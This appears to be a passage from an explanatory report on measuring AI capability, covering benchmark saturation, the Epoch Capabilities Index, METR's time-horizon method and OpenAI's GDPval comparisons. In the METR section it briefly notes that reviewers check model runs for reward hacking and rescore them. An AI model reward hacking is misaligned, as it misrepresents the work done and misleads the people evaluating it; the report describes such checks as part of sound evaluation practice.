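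That count depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues did not want a few enormous benchmarks to dominate the results, so they replaced the number of items in the usual formula with its square root. This treats a test with 500 items as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%. Their method gives a standard error of about 9 points for the gap and an index of 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an index of 0.01, so the same benchmark would not count as saturated.

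When the researchers tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although their order changed little. The usual formula can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is probably a high estimate. The index also doesn't measure whether the top models are near the ceiling, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnating rather than saturated.

Benchmarks with hidden test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, too few to rule out a benefit from hiding them. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49.

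Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall, and with so few examples, the effect of age is hard to separate from that of curation. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items.

Age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, but by itself the trend was weak and not statistically significant. About 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. None of these design choices reliably keeps a single benchmark informative for long.

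### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in.

The simplest assumption would be that a model's score rises in a straight line as its capability rises. But scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line has to flatten at both ends, which makes an S-shaped curve. The formula for the curve is

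score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The more the items vary in difficulty, the more gradually scores rise with capability, and the smaller α is. If the items are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

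The table gives expected scores on two imaginary benchmarks that both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability (C) | Score when difficulty is 120 | Score when difficulty is 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 8% |
| 130 | 73% | 18% |
| 140 | 88% | 38% |
| 150 | 95% | 62% |
| 160 | 98% | 82% |

When capability rises from 140 to 150, the score rises from 38% to 62% on the harder benchmark but only from 88% to 95% on the easier one. Someone who saw only the easier benchmark might think progress was stalling.

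Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests. Epoch AI has published scores on GSM8K and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Of these two tests, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K (54%), and GPT-5 has a score only on OTIS Mock AIME (87%). GPT-4o mini took both and scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME.

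Under the formula, the capability gap between two models equals the gap in their log-odds on a shared benchmark divided by the benchmark's slope, α. GPT-4o mini leads Mistral 7B by 2.15 in log-odds on GSM8K, or 14 index points if the slope is 0.15. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o mini by 4.49 on the competition problems, or 24 index points if the slope is 0.19. GPT-5 is therefore about 38 points above Mistral 7B. These slopes are approximations that reproduce Epoch AI's own values of 112 for Mistral 7B, 126 for GPT-4o mini and 150 for GPT-5.

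In practice, the comparison uses all the available scores, not just those of one linking model. A program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, so a new result for one model can slightly change the values of others. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

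Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because the scores alone do not determine the numbers on it. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all while halving the slopes. The Celsius scale was originally set in a similar way, taking its 0 and 100 from the freezing and boiling of water. The index has no maximum. Equal steps on it represent equal gains only if the formula's assumptions hold, a limitation that Lewis compares to that of IQ.

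### How precise the index is

Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in its record of leading models, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with intervals of similar width. The index scores are too close to rank these three models by capability with any confidence, but they clearly separate all three from GPT-5.

Saturated benchmarks contribute little to such estimates of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 50% would gain about 2.5 percentage points for each index point, but one that scores 95% would gain only about half a point. A sampling error of 2 percentage points would therefore shift the capability estimate by less than 1 index point for the first model and by about 4 for the second. Very hard benchmarks have the same weakness when scores are near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably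 overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have done well.

Combining benchmarks averages out some of their faults, but not the ones they share. For example, developers can train for many popular benchmarks at once. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so these models may be further behind the leaders than the index suggests. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by using its own tests and independent leaderboards.

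The choice of benchmarks matters too. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, the same questions would count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use answers to individual questions, which would avoid this problem, but only overall scores are available for many benchmarks.

Even so, the long record can help answer questions that no single benchmark could, such as how much progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used the same training method with different amounts of computation, so the comparison showed how much extra computation improved capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability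 falls about sixfold each year. Because they had only three families of four models each, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year.

### Whether one number is enough

The index simplifies by treating a model as having a single capability, but it still predicts scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. The index also predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, better than most single benchmarks do.

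Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary would be strongly correlated, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Rankings differ more between benchmarks when the models were released within a few months of one another, and customers are usually choosing between models like these.

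#### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general trend. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and roughly equal, so a model that scored high on it generally did well across the benchmarks.

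The second component gave positive weights to tasks that involve operating a computer or working through many steps, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

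This second component was only slightly larger than expected in random data. The analysis also had to fill in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. Still, Anthropic had put much of its effort into coding agents, so the pattern fits what outsiders knew of its priorities.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the first component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but in a contingent one, a model with a high index may still be bad at a job that nobody has trained it for.

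Epoch AI took Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. That gap has since closed, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, or its general improvements may have carried over, and the scores can't show which. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, but outsiders rarely know what a model has seen in training.

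#### Size and ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers another explanation for the dominant first component, which is that it mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical method that extracts what the scores have in common will find size first, just as it would find age first in test scores from children of different ages. Size is not an ability, however, and anyone can look it up for models whose makers publish it.

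In a thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects a set of abilities and those abilities affect its benchmark scores, allowing for measurement error. He compared it with two existing approaches, using results from a public leaderboard. Factor analysis, the standard method in psychology, leaves out size. Kearns's model fitted the data better, after accounting for its complexity, and did not produce the single dominant factor that factor analysis did. Scaling-law methods predict performance from size but leave out measurement error, and his model was more accurate than they were at predicting scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

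This is a good reason not to treat the first component as the machine equivalent of general intelligence. The index is still just as useful for tracking progress, since people who want to know how capable models have become usually don't mind whether the gains came from size. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most entries on the leaderboard behind this evidence are adaptations of a few base models. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independently developed models would.

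#### People on the same scale

A single scale works even less well when it includes people. Most people do well on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Giving each person and model a single capability score can't reproduce both results, whatever difficulty is assigned to each benchmark.

A version of the index from August 2026 deals with this by using four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and the question-answering tests of earlier years. It includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the expert groups on abstract puzzles.

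Estimating more abilities requires more data, and only about 6% of the possible scores were available. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The version that worked assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four-ability index is more realistic than a single number, but its results depend more on its makers' assumptions.

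### Predicting scores on other tasks

A practical test of any such measure is whether it predicts a model's performance on tasks the model has not attempted. Krumdick and colleagues gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, programming and business problems. In each of 20 trials, they held back ten models and used the answers of the other 55 to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on, assuming one general ability and a few narrower ones.

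They then tested each of the ten models, choosing each new question based on the model's earlier answers. A question is most informative when the model has about an even chance of getting it right, because an answer that is certain to be right or wrong adds no information. The program also prioritises questions that are relevant to many other tasks, because it has several abilities to estimate. It could then predict a model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 points after 128.

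This is strong evidence that benchmarks overlap a great deal, and the overlap could be used to save money. Krumdick and colleagues cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000 by favouring questions that use fewer tokens.

The results also give some evidence about how many abilities are needed. When the researchers chose the same questions for every model in advance, the version with a single ability was about as accurate as the version with several for up to 32 questions. The version with several abilities was more accurate when they used more questions or adapted the questions to each model. One number therefore captures most of what a short test can show, though a longer test can also show something about a model's particular strengths.

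Although the 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, the program already had the other 55 models' answers to them, so the experiment doesn't show that 16 questions can predict performance on a kind of task that no model has been tested on. A 7-point error would also be too large to rank the leading models, whose scores are often closer together than that. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

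### Testing for acceleration

A long record on one scale can also show whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their data, where the annual rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units on their scale, a factor of 1.95.

Ho and colleagues' method raises many false alarms, however. In simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. It did detect real accelerations quickly, usually within two or three months of a doubling in the rate of progress. The researchers therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for others to investigate, not to prove that one occurred.

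Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test from April that is more demanding than looking for a bend in past data. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, to the early part of the record. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A complicated curve can always be made to fit past data closely, but this gives it no advantage in predicting results that were not used to fit it.

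They applied this to four measures.

| Measure | Based on | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 40 benchmarks | Yes |
| Time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No sign of it |

For the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's later figures for its index, which run into the summer of 2026, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6.

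There is good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but it doesn't establish how fast future progress will be. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and their forecasts soon diverge. The cause of the speedup is also uncertain. When reasoning models appeared in late 2024, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation before answering. These changes all came within a few months, so we can't separate their effects using the available record.

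### Verifiable tasks and general progress

The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A program can easily mark thousands of attempts at mathematics or coding problems. It is much harder to check automatically whether a legal argument is persuasive or a research idea is worth pursuing, so this kind of training may have helped less on such tasks.

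Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so the tasks that are easiest to use for training are the most likely to be in the benchmarks. An index built from these benchmarks could speed up more than AI's abilities as a whole. Adding more benchmarks of the same type would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

The three measures are not fully independent either. The mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, so agreement among the three results is less convincing than it would be if they shared no scores.

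WeirdML did not show an acceleration, even though it also consists of programming tasks that a computer marks. This suggests that easy checking is not enough to produce one. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual conditions explain the difference. A model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. On that view, progress sped up in the kinds of work that developers trained models to do, and being easy to check was only part of what made a task suitable for training.

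The test may also have missed a real speedup in progress on WeirdML. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. One benchmark with a short history can't show that progress elsewhere was steady.

At most, the April study supports the claim that AI's progress in mathematics and programming sped up around 2024. Whether progress also sped up in medicine, law or management is unknown. Finding out would require benchmarks in those fields that cover models from both before and after the change.

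## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A gain of ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons became one of the best known in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

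### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can grade. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of very short tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one might be to train a program that sorts data into categories.

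METR then times professionals with about five years' relevant experience, whom it pays to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the models. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. A typical task has about four human attempts. But for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

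Next, the model attempts each task six times in a scaffold, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success on tasks of each length. The log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises, which is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

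Here, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model's success rate is 80% when (t/h)^0.6 equals 0.25. This makes t/h about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
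|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

This model has a two-hour horizon, but it fails one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes and completes one in five that take 20 hours. The 50% success rate at two hours is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

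The 80% horizon depends more on the shape of the curve than the 50% horizon does. In January 2026 METR published a list of the method's limits by Thomas Kwa, a main author on the March 2025 paper. He notes that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve gets flatter and its 80% horizon can fall.

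*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The models ranked in nearly the same order under both curves, and their horizons were of similar magnitude. In the two-hour example, though, an exponential curve that starts at 100% would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes instead of 12.

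*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and in this analysis the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The correction shifts the whole trend without changing its slope much, so it changes forecasts by at most about a year. But the analysis treats the human times as exact, which its author acknowledges could be a serious weakness.

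### From seconds to a working week

The March 2025 paper reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of about 3.3 each year. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a suite enlarged from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the tasks also changed the horizons of models METR had already tested.

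| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on enlarged suite | Interval on enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 min | 4 min | 2 min to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

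The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so growth looked faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

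Even the larger suite soon ran short of difficult tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. To estimate a model's 50% horizon accurately, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends mainly on assumptions about the curve's shape.

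In March, METR corrected a mistake in its program, a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

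METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. Drawing on press coverage, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

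METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Some press accounts say it was about every four months, which makes the trend look steadier than it was. The new doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, so it fits the faster growth of recent years and is not clear evidence of a further speedup.

Kwa recalls that the original trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes about two doublings, so at the faster recent rate a model would get there around the middle of 2027. But most human times in the new suite are estimates. If experts estimated a week for a set of tasks that people could finish in half a week, the horizon would be too long by one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress.

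### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also tried models on work that a computer can't easily grade. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the first test are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar was lower than the standard METR would require for its own research, but neither account explains where the bar was. The summary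 above Faisal's article goes too far in saying that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, because METR rated Opus 5.5 borderline above it.

The results suggest that models' ability to complete long software tasks doesn't fully carry over to choosing what is worth testing, which is a large part of research. Models had improved within a year, but the update has too few judgment tasks to measure how quickly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's attempt to include them.

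### How exact the numbers are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the old suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa writes that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

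Much of the uncertainty comes from the people METR timed. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's contractors, and an ordinary average of the contractors' times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, because someone who gives up after five hours would have needed longer than that to finish.

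*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and estimated how much these choices matter. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

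The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Suppose METR lists one model at one hour and its successor at two hours, but all the human times should be 2.3 times as long. The correct horizons are then 2.3 and 4.6 hours, and the second is still twice the first. This is why Kwa still defends the long-run trend while doubting the figures for particular models. The original tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in individual times have little effect on the slope of the trend.

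An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. If it had, the recorded times would be too short for long tasks relative to short ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart suggests. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. A consistent error in the estimates could make the 2025 acceleration look larger or smaller than it was. The November update relies even more on estimates, so its 3.6-month doubling time is less certain than the original seven-month figure, which covered six years and mostly shorter tasks.

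### Human time and difficulty

A horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated how difficult each task was for models and found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation.

Nguyen and Fithian looked for places where the straight line fits badly by replacing it with a flexible curve, using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of the January suite. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

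To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families, fitted the curve to some families and used it to predict results on the others. The curve was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. The flat stretch matters much less for models whose horizons are now measured in hours or days.

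The reanalysis also produced an unexpected result in METR's favour. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly matched METR's horizons and were closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's straight line passes over the flat stretch where the corrected horizons would jump. Its chart may therefore show how ability has grown better than it shows the exact length of task a model can do.

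In some other kinds of work, the time a task takes people has little or no connection to how hard it is for models. METR found little correlation between human time and models' success on questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. Where there is no connection, a horizon gives almost no information, because a model is about as likely to succeed on long tasks as on short ones.

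Where horizons do make sense, they vary widely between domains. Kwa says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon always depends on the set of tasks as well as the model, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* likewise warns against treating it as a constant of the model.

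Nguyen and Fithian used data in which the longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the same relationship continues for tasks of weeks or months. If the curve has another flat stretch there, horizons could jump from a week to several months after a modest improvement. If the curve is steep there, horizons could seem to stall while models continued to improve.

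### Training for the test

AI companies can also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* observes that during 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data contained only 14 tasks. The topic of each HCAST task was public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks that took two to four hours, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. A company that trained its model on similar contests could lengthen the model's horizon considerably, perhaps without intending to.

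One reader replied that this affects the figures for particular models more than the overall trend, which covers six years and also appears in other datasets. If the trend came from leaked tasks, it should disappear when the public HCAST tasks are left out. A rerun using only the fully private HCAST tasks, RE-Bench and the very short tasks provides some direct evidence for the reply, since it gave a similar date for a one-month horizon, though with much wider error bars.

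Keeping tasks private does not stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar ones, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of practice raised scores. METR is especially exposed because it needs tasks that a computer can grade, and Kwa points out that any such task can also be used for training. To avoid overstating how well models do real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training, which Kwa thinks is hard.

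Like most benchmark makers, METR mainly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If its researchers are good at guessing what will improve next, horizons will rise faster on METR's tasks than on a random selection of software work. The growth is still real, and a company with well-specified programming tasks can benefit from it.

### What a horizon does not mean

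A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unsupervised. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could work on them at once. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that can be understood only from the earlier ones.

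An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job. METR's contractors came to each task with little background, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish in much less time. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

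Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data from inside AI companies. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks that employees gave to models at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. This is good evidence that a horizon from METR's tasks is a poor guide to ordinary research work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's estimates rely on converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, which adds to METR's own error. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long even for its own tasks, much of the gap comes from curve fitting rather than the messiness of real work. Employees may also have given the models some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses in his essay.

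Managers deciding what to delegate need to know how much harm failures would do and how easily someone can spot them. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate horizons at such high success rates with its current task suites. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

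Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate a gain in speed from a time horizon, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

Horizons of months or years are harder still to interpret. Most projects of that length involve collaboration, while METR's original tasks involve none. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite includes a continuing exchange with a person. Forecasters who extend the trend also have to guess whether each doubling will be easier than the last.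 In one forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing that assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

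## Comparisons with paid professional work

A time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the result. Some newer benchmarks therefore give a model the instructions and files from a job that a professional has already completed, such as a legal memo, a sales forecast or an animated advertisement. People then compare the model's work with the professional's. This method suits work that has no single right answer.

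### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by the tasks' importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US government database.

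Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned work from their own careers into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional delivered. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them, five for each occupation. Half of those 220 would take a professional five hours or more.

Another professional from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and ranking two or more deliverables without being told who made them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine verdicts per task. The win-or-tie rate is the share of verdicts in which the grader preferred the model's work or thought it equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in October 2025, at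 47.6%.

That is further from equality than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If graders call a tie in 10% of comparisons, two equally good professionals would each have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. The comparison was also not fully blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

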